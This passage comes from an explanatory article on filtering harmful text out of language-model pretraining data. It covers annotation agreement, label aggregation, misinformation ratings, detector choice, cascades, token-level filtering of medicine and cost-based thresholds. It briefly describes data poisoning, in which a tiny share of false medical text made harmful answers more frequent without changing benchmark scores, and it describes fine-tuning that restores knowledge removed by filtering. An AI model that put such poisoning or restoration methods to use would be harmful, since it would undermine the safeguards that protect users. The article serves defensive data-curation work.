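| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

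Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Raw agreement of 73.9% is weaker than it sounds, because people often agree by accident when one answer is much more common than the other. In the group that gave personal opinions, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67%.

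The control group is the most instructive for developers. Its members were given a definition and told to apply it, yet they agreed with one another no more than people who were giving their opinions. Labels based on a one-sentence definition of harm therefore reflect annotators' opinions, even though they appear to follow a rule.

A filter has to treat similar documents alike, so it needs prescriptive labels. However, high agreement shows only that annotators applied the rule consistently. If the rule treats a dialect as abusive, 20 annotators can apply it with a kappa of 0.78 and still produce wrong labels. Descriptive labels are useful earlier, while the developer is still writing the rule, because they reveal which texts people dispute and which groups a draft rule would overlook. They are also expensive, because a representative set of opinions takes dozens or hundreds of annotators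 per text, according to Röttger and colleagues.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline led them to each label. Most projects keep only the label. With the extra record, a developer who changes the rule on quoted slurs, for example, could find the affected documents and relabel only those.

### Combining five annotators' answers

Annotators will sometimes disagree even when the guidelines are good. Suppose five annotators, A to E, decide whether each of six posts is hateful. A and B belong to a group that one of the posts insults in coded language. D and E have misread the guidelines and flag any post that contains a slur. The developer can take a majority vote, treat a post as harmful if at least one annotator flags it, or keep the average of the five labels.

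| Post | Flagged by | Majority vote | Any one flags | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial slur aimed at a person | A, B, C, D, E | Harmful | Harmful | 1.0 |
| Hostile joke about immigrants | A, B, C | Harmful | Harmful | 0.6 |
| Coded insult | A, B | Harmless | Harmful | 0.4 |
| News report that quotes a slur | D, E | Harmless | Harmful | 0.4 |
| Friendly greeting in a dialect | E | Harmless | Harmful | 0.2 |
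| Bus timetable | Nobody | Harmless | Harmless | 0.0 |

The majority vote marks two posts as harmful and the any-one rule marks five. A detector trained on the majority labels would learn to allow coded insults, while one trained on the any-one labels would learn to flag news reports and friendly greetings. The averages keep more information, and the developer can later convert them into either of the other sets by choosing a cut-off. But they give the coded insult and the news report the same score, even though the insult's score reflects knowledge that the other annotators lacked and the news report's score reflects a mistake.

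The size of these effects follows from probability. If a share *p* of possible annotators would flag a text, and the developer picks five of them at random, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. The chance that a majority flags it is the chance that at least three do.

| Share who would flag the text | Chance of a majority | Chance that any one flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 23% |
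| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |

If the first row describes harmless texts that annotators occasionally flag by accident, the any-one rule wrongly excludes nearly a quarter of them. If the second row describes insults that only a fifth of annotators recognise, a majority vote misses 94% of them. Oesterling and colleagues found similar misses in their data, where most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. They suggest adding those groups' rules to the majority's. Each added rule can only mark more text as unsafe, so this will catch more missed harms but also wrongly exclude more harmless text.

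For most offensive speech, a majority vote among annotators who know the relevant dialects and groups is a reasonable default. For texts about weapons, it makes more sense to label a text harmful if any one annotator flags it, preferably with a second expert reviewing each text that only one person flagged. None of these methods helps when all the annotators share a blind spot. Five people who don't know a dialect will tend to make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

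### Source ratings and fact-checks for misinformation

Annotators of misinformation face a different problem, because they cannot always tell whether a claim is true by reading it carefully. The answer may also change over time. A page from early 2020 stating that there was no approved COVID-19 vaccine was correct then and wrong a year later. Nobody can research every page in a corpus, so a developer has to rely on judgements from other sources, each of which has typical errors.

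| Method | What it judges | Typical false exclusion | Typical missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-credibility list | A whole website | An accurate page on a poor site | A false page on a good site, or any page on an unrated one |
| Fact-check | One claim | A page that quotes the claim to refute it | A claim that nobody has checked |
| Knowledge graph | A relation, such as which drug treats which disease | A discovery too recent for the database | A misleading page whose separate statements are true |

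Source-credibility lists are the easiest to apply, since a program only has to look up the web address. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that they generally correlated highly, even though the subject is contested. The researchers then combined ratings into a single list of 11,520 domains. The company NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources in its *News Reliability Ratings*, with scores from 0 to 100, and lists AI providers among its users.

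These lists leave out most of the web, including most blogs, forums and small organisations. The developer has to decide whether to keep or remove unrated sites, and that decision may affect more pages than the ratings do. Adding more lists doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combine lists ranging from 13 domains to 11,519. The largest is probably a version of the list by Lin and colleagues, which already merges other experts' ratings. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also drew on earlier lists for *CRED-1*, their open list, and advise users to treat it as one signal among many.

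A developer who filters data by ratings such as NewsGuard's also takes on the disputes over them, which can end up in court. NewsGuard has sued the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which openly takes NewsGuard's side, says the agency acted after the conservative broadcaster Newsmax objected to its rating. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm an FTC investigation and merger settlement had caused the company.

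Labelling by source can also train a detector to rely on writing style instead of accuracy. Researchers often give a post the rating of the site it links to. *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (2025), for instance, identified unreliable posts by whether they linked to sites with low ratings for factual reporting. If most false examples come from a few sensational sites, a classifier can score well by recognising sensational writing. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested seven misinformation detectors and found that they performed significantly worse when such shortcuts no longer predicted the correct label. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that detectors misclassify real news as fake after a language model has paraphrased it without changing the facts. Celebrity journalism may be misclassified for a similar reason, although style is so far only a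 plausible explanation.

Fact-checks are more precise because a person has researched the particular claim, but there are few of them. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites an estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year from more than 400 organisations. The organisations also choose different claims to check. Lee, Xiong and colleagues compared two American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) and found only 749 matching claims among 11,639, or 6.4%.

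At first, 228 of the 749 pairs of verdicts appeared to conflict. After the team examined them by hand and adjusted for differences in rating, only one real conflict remained. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the rating scales, not the facts. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024) points out that one organisation may call a claim misleading while another calls it mostly true. A program that automatically converts terms such as "mostly false", "misleading" and "mixed" into labels would create hundreds of contradictions that the fact-checkers never intended.

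The developer must also decide where on such a scale misinformation begins. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) tested seven models against PolitiFact's graded verdicts and found that their measured performance depended heavily on this cut-off. All seven did best with the same one. Adopting a cut-off for that reason would be a mistake, because the detector's performance would then determine what counts as harmful. Whether a half-true claim belongs in the training data should depend on the developer's definition of harmful content.

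### Why filters remove debunking

An article that refutes a false claim normally has to repeat it, so a detector that looks for the claim's wording may barely distinguish the refutation from the falsehood. Philosophers call the relevant distinction the difference between using words and mentioning them. Writing that a vaccine is gene therapy uses the claim, while writing that "the claim that the vaccine is gene therapy is wrong" only mentions it.

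In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on harmful statements paired with replies that opposed them. The next table gives the share of harmless replies each detector flagged as misinformation and the share of false statements it missed.

| Detector | Replies wrongly flagged | False statements missed |
|---|---|---|
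| RoBERTa fake-news classifier | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

The small RoBERTa classifier had learned to recognise the topic and little else. It had the highest recall of the three, so a developer who checked only for missed harms would have chosen it. The same problem affected hate speech, where GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements.

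The models seem to have made many of these errors because they confused use with mention. For replies where GPT-4 had mistaken mention for use in a separate test, it wrongly flagged 15.8%, compared with 4.5% of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. These models are now old and current ones probably do better, but a developer with trillions of tokens to filter may still use a small classifier for most of them.

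Annotators can prevent part of the problem by labelling refutations as a separate class, much as Mendu and colleagues did with topical pages, and by including many of them among the harmless examples. Source lists protect debunking on well-rated news and fact-checking sites, but not a doctor's reply on a forum full of false cures. Removing that reply does more damage than an ordinary false exclusion, because if some copies of the false claim get past the filter, the model learns the claim without the correction.

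### Medical falsehoods and knowledge graphs

Even a tiny amount of misinformation can affect a model. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues in which false medical text made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

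Alber and colleagues screened the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relations between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. This kind of check breaks a text into simple statements and looks for each one in the graph. The screening caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, with a precision of about 80%. An advantage of the method is that the result doesn't depend on a text's style or its publisher's reputation. It works best in fields like medicine, where experts maintain large databases of agreed facts, and would be much less useful for a claim about what a politician meant.

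These figures are for screening answers, and a developer shouldn't expect the same precision when screening a corpus. If 0.001% of documents were false, or ten in a million, a detector with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents would remove about 10,000 harmless documents to catch nine false ones. Many of the 10,000 would probably be medical pages about new or disputed treatments, because the graph is least likely to contain their claims.

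### Expert labels for hazardous instructions

Crowdworkers can't reliably judge whether a laboratory protocol would work or whether a piece of code would help an attacker break into a computer. Experts can, but even they disagree about degrees of danger. For *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts, with an average of more than five years' practical experience, to score 430 requests for a proof of concept, a small demonstration that a software flaw exists. Each score estimates how close a correct answer would bring someone to an attack. A 1 means the answer only shows that the flaw is reachable, and a 4 means it would work as an attack with almost no changes.

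Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. More of them (82.4%) agreed on whether a request was on the safe side (1 or 2) or the risky side (3 or 4), which matters most for a filter, but more than one pair in six still disagreed. Saebo and colleagues used the majority score if there was one and otherwise the rounded average. When the average fell halfway between two scores, the most senior expert's vote decided whether to round up or down.

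They also tested the scores against results, which few labelling projects can do. They gave two AI models a working proof of concept and measured how often each model turned it into a full attack. With proofs the experts scored 4, the first model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without the proof, and the second on 26, up from 21. With proofs scored 3, the first model's successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24, and the second's from 11 to 18. The experts' scores therefore reflected real differences in how much help an answer gives. Security researchers can run such a test on an isolated computer. An equivalent test for a pathogen would require making it, so labels in biology have to depend much more on judgement.

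Experts can agree much more closely when the rubric covers something visible in the text. *BioDisclose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.93 between human annotators who graded biomedical answers on four levels of disclosure. It is easier to see how much detail an answer contains than to judge how much work an attacker would still have to do. The remaining work is closer to what a developer wants to know, so a higher kappa does not necessarily mean a better label.

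### Proxy labels

Because expert time is scarce, developers often use a proxy label, which records something that is easy to determine and usually accompanies the hazard. Examples are a paper's journal or subject heading, or the organism a protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues used the organism, which does not show how dangerous a protein is.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a biosecurity classifier that associated a protein's origin with harm. Its three false alarms were a tick protein used in research on blood thinners, an antimicrobial substance from a disease-causing bacterium, and a *Staphylococcus aureus* protein used to study inflammation. All three have legitimate uses, but their origins resemble those of harmful proteins. The classifier's misses came from the same ambiguity. Changing the threshold would therefore reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other,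 and correcting both would require labels that distinguish function from origin.

Test questions can also serve as a proxy. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Saebo and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the risk from knowledge rather than a test of what someone could do with a model's help. If a developer labels a document as hazardous whenever it helps answer such questions, the filter may remove textbook background that the questions happen to cover. It may also miss practical advice on why an experiment fails, because such advice is harder to put into a multiple-choice question.

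### Labels written by language models

Language models can label far more text than experts can, and on some rubrics they match experts closely. *SciHazard* (2026) used a committee of models to grade scientific questions on both how hazardous the material is and what the user apparently intends. Experts from 12 disciplines graded 360 of the questions with the same rubric. Their agreement with the committee was 0.96 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

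Much of this success probably comes from the rubric. It has clear categories of intent, from defensive research to explicit weaponisation, and it is often clear from a question which one applies. Web pages in a pretraining corpus have no user and often no stated purpose, so the committee might do worse on them. The experts and models also used the same rubric, so the figure isn't evidence of how well the rubric measures danger.

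Models have particular trouble labelling text that sounds dangerous. In *BioDisclose*, the automated grader agreed with the final human labels on 91.2% of answers. In distinguishing detailed disclosure from general discussion, it identified detailed answers with 91.1% recall and 85.4% precision. The most consequential errors were close to that boundary, where an answer may be full of advanced terminology but give no practical help. A filter trained on such labels would probably remove review articles and lecture notes.

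Different models also apply different standards. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10–20% of them. When two models disagree about whether a text is safe, one of them must be wrong, so a disagreement rate of 15% means that their error rates add up to at least 15%. The models were older, and the dataset came without detailed guidelines, so their position was similar to that of the control group in the hate-speech experiment. Including full guidelines in the prompt might reduce the disagreement.

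A vote among several models can hide mistakes that the models share, just as a vote among similar people can. A detector trained on the resulting labels then learns the same mistakes, as Mendu and colleagues' small classifier did. If the developer also uses a language model to write the test documents, as Chen and colleagues did, the test may miss these mistakes altogether.

A few hundred expert labels are enough to expose the most common mistakes if the developer chooses the documents carefully. A random sample of the web would contain almost no hazardous text, so experts should concentrate on borderline documents and those the models disagree about. They should also label some documents that every model labelled the same way, because the models may all have made the same mistake. The experts should label each document before they see the models' answers.

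## Choosing the detector and how much text it removes at a time

Once the labels exist, the developer can choose a detector. The cost of running it matters a great deal, because it has to process every document in a corpus that may contain trillions of tokens. The developer also has to decide whether to remove a whole website, one page, one sentence or a few words when the detector flags something.

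### Five kinds of detector

| Detector | Computing cost | Typical false exclusion | Typical missed harm | Changing the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Almost none | A sex-education page with a listed word | Abuse or instructions in ordinary words | Edit the list |
| Site blocklist | Almost none | A harmless page on a listed site | Any page on an unlisted site | Edit the list |
| Bag-of-words classifier | Low | A page that shares its vocabulary with harmful ones | Harm in unusual wording | Relabel and retrain |
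| Fine-tuned encoder | Moderate | A news report that quotes abuse | Harm unlike the training examples | Relabel and retrain |
| Prompted language model | High | Technical text that sounds dangerous | Depends on the model and prompt | Rewrite the prompt and retest |

Word lists and site blocklists need no training, and a blocklist can discard a page before its content is analyzed. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) uses one this way to drop adult sites. But two lists written for similar purposes can remove different text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentions people listed in a public database. The obscenity list used to filter C4 mostly matched sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". A list of hate terms mostly matched words about race and gender, but one of its five most frequent matches was the phrase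 "married to".

A bag-of-words classifier counts the words and short phrases in a text and learns from labelled examples how strongly each one indicates harm. It ignores most of the word order. An encoder is a fairly small language model that represents each word according to the words around it. Developers fine-tune it by training it further on their own labels.

Gowtham and colleagues classified 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes with fastText, a bag-of-words program, and in 1,290 minutes with a 110-million-parameter encoder. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that classifying 15 trillion tokens would take about 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips with a classifier based on a language model, or 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors with fastText. Both teams were selecting good text, not removing harmful text, but the computing work is much the same. Even 6,000 chip-hours is a small expense compared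 with training a large model on that much text, so a company with a large budget has little reason to settle for the cheapest detector.

Cheap classifiers can be accurate on familiar material. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety rules. When the test prompts resembled the training prompts, a simple classifier costing $0.17 per million requests did about as well as a fine-tuned language model costing $13.54. More expensive models did not always handle unfamiliar prompts better. One fine-tuned encoder's recall fell from 95.5% to 47.9% on a second collection of prompts.

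With encoders, training on the right labels matters more than the choice of model. Mendu and colleagues started with HateBERT, an encoder built to recognise hate speech, and it found only 29% of the toxic pages in their test set. After they fine-tuned it on labels for all five of their harm categories, it found 78%. Switching to other encoders then raised F1 by only a point or two, as did doubling how much text the encoder could process at once. GPT-4o labelled this test set, so these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. A ready-made detector has the same weakness as the original HateBERT. Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity, found 51% of the toxic pages in the team's expert-labelled set.

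A prompted language model is the easiest detector to change, because the developer states the rule in plain language and, as *CascadeFilter* (2026) points out, doesn't have to train a classifier for each new rule. But the cost grows with the number and length of the documents. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned encoders cost $7 to $11 per million requests and prompted models cost $463 to $2,702, yet the prompted models did not beat the best encoder. A billion of these short texts would cost at most $11,000 with an encoder and at least $463,000 with a prompted model. Web pages would usually cost more because they are longer.

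A prompt that works with one model may fail with another. Mendu and colleagues tuned their prompt for GPT-4o, which found 79% of the toxic pages. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% and Gemma 2 27B found 23%. Newer models probably follow such prompts more reliably, but a developer who changes the model still has to measure the errors again.

For a large corpus, the usual compromise is to have a prompted model label a sample and then train an encoder on the labeled sample. This doesn't always lower quality. In the CBRN experiment by Chen and colleagues, the small trained classifier was the better filter.

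Detectors of similar overall quality can flag different texts. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, a fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText did. A developer who picks one is partly choosing which kind of offence to remove. General quality filters can't replace either detector. One that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but left in about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

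### Cascades

A developer who doesn't have enough compute to run the best detector on every document can first run one that needs less. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the first detector releases most documents as harmless and passes the suspicious ones to the second. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a simple first test quickly ruled out most candidates. In *Deep Ignorance*, a keyword list passed suspicious documents to a fine-tuned encoder.

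The earlier example can show how a cascade affects errors. Its imaginary corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 5,000 of them harmful, and its detector flags 90% of harmful documents and 1% of harmless ones. The cascade pairs that detector with one that uses less compute and flags 95% of harmful documents and 10% of harmless ones.

| Detector | Harmful documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Recall | Precision |
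|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap only | 4,750 | 99,500 | 95% | 4.6% |
| Costly only | 4,500 | 9,950 | 90% | 31% |
| Cheap, then costly | 4,275 | 995 | 85.5% | 81% |

The second detector, which uses more compute, now has to process only 104,250 documents. But recall is lower than with either detector alone, because a harmful document that the first stage releases never reaches the second. Adding more stages can only reduce recall further. Three stages that each pass on 95% of the harmful documents they receive would together catch 86% of them. Precision rises when the second stage clears a larger share of the harmless documents it receives than of the harmful ones.

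The 81% precision in the table is optimistic because it assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. An encoder may well also misclassify a harmless vaccine protocol full of alarming keywords. In the worst case, all 9,950 harmless documents that the costly detector would flag are among the suspects. Precision is then 30%, and the cascade saves money without improving accuracy.

The first stage of a filtering cascade should flag generously, because later stages can't recover what it misses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a cascade for finding factual web pages. Running an 8-billion-parameter classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. With lighter filters in front, the classifier processed only about 5% of the corpus, and the cascade kept about 95% of the relevant pages using less than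 a tenth of the compute. It was built to keep the pages it selected, but the same arithmetic applies to removing them.

High recall in a first stage is hard to verify. Mendu and colleagues wrote a deliberately broad prompt that reduced a million pages to about 50,000 that might be harmful. They first tested it on roughly 200 harmful pages found through search engines, and it caught all of them. Even with 200 randomly chosen harmful pages, a perfect score would still be compatible with missing about 1.5% of all harmful pages. Pages found by searching for a harmful topic are probably also easier to recognise than most harmful pages.

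*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes a more systematic method. The developer has the expensive model label a sample, estimates the cheap stage's recall at various thresholds, and picks a threshold that meets the target recall. Recall is measured against the expensive model's labels, so it doesn't account for harmful text that the expensive model also misses. *CascadeFilter* recommends choosing the thresholds of all stages together, since the best threshold for one stage depends on the others.

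Developers can also run two detectors on the same text and remove whatever either one flags. This has the opposite effect from a cascade, because it can only raise recall and it removes everything that either detector wrongly flags. Combining fastText and profanity-check this way would have flagged about 3,900 sentences in Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, nearly 50% more than fastText alone.

### Sites, documents, sentences and tokens

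Suppose an online biology textbook has a 5,000-word chapter, and 250 of those words describe something the developer wants to keep out of the model. Blocking the site removes the whole book. A document filter that treats the chapter as one document must either remove all of it, including 4,750 harmless words, or keep all of it. A filter that works on sentences or tokens can remove just the 250-word passage.

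Removing less at a time can preserve a lot of text. Gowtham and colleagues first built a pipeline that rejected whole documents, partly using C4's word list, and it left 23.4 billion tokens. They then dropped the list and deleted unwanted lines instead, which left 27.2 billion tokens, and a model trained on them scored slightly better on general benchmarks. They also changed several other rules, so dropping the word list explains only part of the difference.

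Removing smaller units of text works better for some harms than others. If a news report quotes a slur, deleting the slur allows the rest of the report to stay in the dataset. Deleting the slurs from a page of racial abuse leaves most of the hostility, which is spread over the whole text. Hazardous instructions are more often concentrated in particular passages, and deleting the key steps can make the rest useless to an attacker. However, finding those passages requires a detector that can judge a few words at a time, and the deletions leave gaps in the text.

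### Filtering medicine token by token

The most detailed study of these choices is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published in January 2026. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to filter out medicine while keeping biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or childcare.

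Filtering whole documents meant either discarding much harmless text or leaving many medical passages in this corpus. The document detector flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Medical passages were also scattered through other documents, and only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

Labelling individual tokens by hand would have been very slow. Rathi and Radford instead used a four-step procedure based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic.

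1. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In this way the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
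4. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, because running the autoencoder on the entire corpus would have cost too much.

The classifier combined two language models, one that read text from left to right and one from right to left, so it could use the words on both sides of "virus" to decide whether it meant a disease or a computer program. With 224 million parameters, it reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose encoder of 395 million parameters. Part of the advantage came from pretraining it on a corpus that was half medical papers. In a separate test, several classifiers each removed 20% of the tokens, and those with better scores were also better filters.

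They tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact but may let the model pick up some medicine from the context. Removal prevents this but breaks up sentences.

To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, which the researchers treated as equal recall, the token-filtered model was better at biology.

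The gap between the methods widened with model size. The researchers measured each method's effect as a compute slowdown, which is the computing power used to train the filtered model divided by the computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

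This measure favours token filtering because token filtering directly affects how well a model predicts medical tokens. The models' answers to questions are better evidence. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. On ordinary health questions, models trained with token filtering gave far fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. One token-filtered model gave bullying and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning. Scores on biology questions fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not change noticeably.

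Filtering was about ten times less effective when the researchers started it only after 40% of the training. A developer therefore can't save money by filtering just the last part of the corpus.

### How easily the knowledge returns

Rathi and Radford also tested how hard the missing knowledge is to restore, which the 7,000-fold slowdown does not measure. They fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until these matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to erase knowledge after training. At the largest size, document filtering took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning did, loss masking took 3 times as much, and token removal took 13 times as much. Token removal was thus about nine times as durable as document filtering.

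*DETER*, a later study by other researchers, found a smaller advantage for token filtering. It compared models of about a billion parameters after each filter had removed a fifth of the tokens. Token filtering took 2.16 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, though 230,000 tokens of medical papers were still enough to undo it. It also did more than twice as much damage on biology questions. Token filtering had suppressed medicine more strongly, so this does not contradict the finding that it does less damage to biology for the same effect on medicine. But a developer who switches from document to token filtering and keeps removing the same amount of text should expect to lose more of the neighbouring subject.

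### Noisy and coarse labels

Few developers will have labels as good as these, so Rathi and Radford tested how much errors matter. They randomly flipped a share of their best classifier's decisions, in both directions, and trained models on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, but additional errors mattered less once there were many.

One proposal is to compensate for a weak detector by lowering its threshold, so that it misses little medical text but flags much more harmless text. Such a filter removes nearly all of the medicine and a smaller share of the biology. A large enough model can then learn biology from what remains, but almost no medicine. In experiments, more aggressive filtering did improve the separation between medicine and other subjects as models grew, but it worsened performance in every subject. These experiments lowered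 the threshold of the best classifier, in models of up to 521 million parameters, so the claim that a lower threshold would compensate for a poor classifier is an extrapolation.

Discarding harmless text may also do more damage to a model when its developers are short of data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large, thoroughly trained models benefit even from text that quality filters normally reject. The study did not test harm filters, but it suggests that removing harmless text usually makes a model worse when data is scarce.

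Coarse labels did much less damage than random errors. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text it came from, and trained token classifiers on those labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than the one trained on token labels, although the difference grew with model size. This helps with subjects such as weapons, where experts might have time to label documents but not individual words.

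Token classifiers could also improve on a poor teacher. A large classifier trained on labels from a much smaller one became more accurate than the smaller one at the token level, but less accurate than it at the document level.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that has no knowledge of a dangerous subject may still need to recognise questions about it to refuse them. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

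The researchers think that refusal is easy to learn here because the model only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. Consistent with this, models with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse only some. The result probably doesn't carry over to offensive speech. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity, since the words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences.

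### From medicine to weapons

These results all come from small models and a stand-in subject. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses, or from documents a user supplies. They also think dual-use knowledge is hard to filter well, and suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

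Their classifier also detects text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for tracing what a model learned from which data, tried to target the effect directly by estimating how much each token contributed to a model's score on biosecurity questions and filtering out the most influential ones. This raised the model's error measure 21 times as much as filtering tokens at random. But a topic classifier would also beat random filtering, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better.

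Medical content is also far more common in educational web pages than weapons knowledge is in any ordinary corpus, so a weapons filter with the same error rates would have much lower precision.

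## Setting the threshold

A lower threshold removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones, so the best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is.

### The cost rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false exclusion, C_FN the cost of a missed harm, and *p* the probability that a document is harmful. Removing the document is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of keeping it is *p* × C_FN. Removal is at least as good as keeping when

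(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out this rule for any decision between two classes. To use it, the developer needs to estimate only how many times worse one error is than the other, not how bad each one is.

| Cost of a missed harm, counted in false exclusions | Remove the document if its probability of harm is at least |
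|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false exclusion, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02. The developer should then remove any document with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful, even if it is very probably harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost the bank the whole sum.

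Elkan also warns against measuring C_FP and C_FN from different baselines. C_FP is how much worse it is to remove a harmless document than to keep it, and C_FN is how much worse it is to keep a harmful document than to remove it. If a page on nerve agents also teaches some ordinary chemistry, C_FN is the harm the page does minus the value of that chemistry. A developer who counts only the harm will set the threshold too low.

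Some filtering errors can matter more than others, just as a fraudulent payment of $5,000 costs a bank more than one of $5. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), a paper on combining classifiers, notes that each record can then have its own threshold. In a text corpus, losing the only good account of a rare disease matters much more than losing one of 10,000 similar pages about flu vaccines. A developer could allow for this by setting a higher threshold for textbooks and medical references than for anonymous forum posts.

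### Why a raw score is not a probability

Most detectors produce scores between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities but often aren't. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of harm, so that about 20 of every 1,000 documents with a score of 0.02 are harmful. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that no decision rule does better than the cost rule when a calibrated score is the only information available.

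Calibration does not make a detector accurate. In the imaginary corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 0.5% are harmful, a detector that gave every document a score of 0.005 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores would not distinguish harmful documents from harmless ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a detector's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

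ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose a detector makes 100 predictions. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right, and it is 70% confident in the other 40 and gets 28 (70%) right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points for the first group and zero for the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15, or 9 percentage points.

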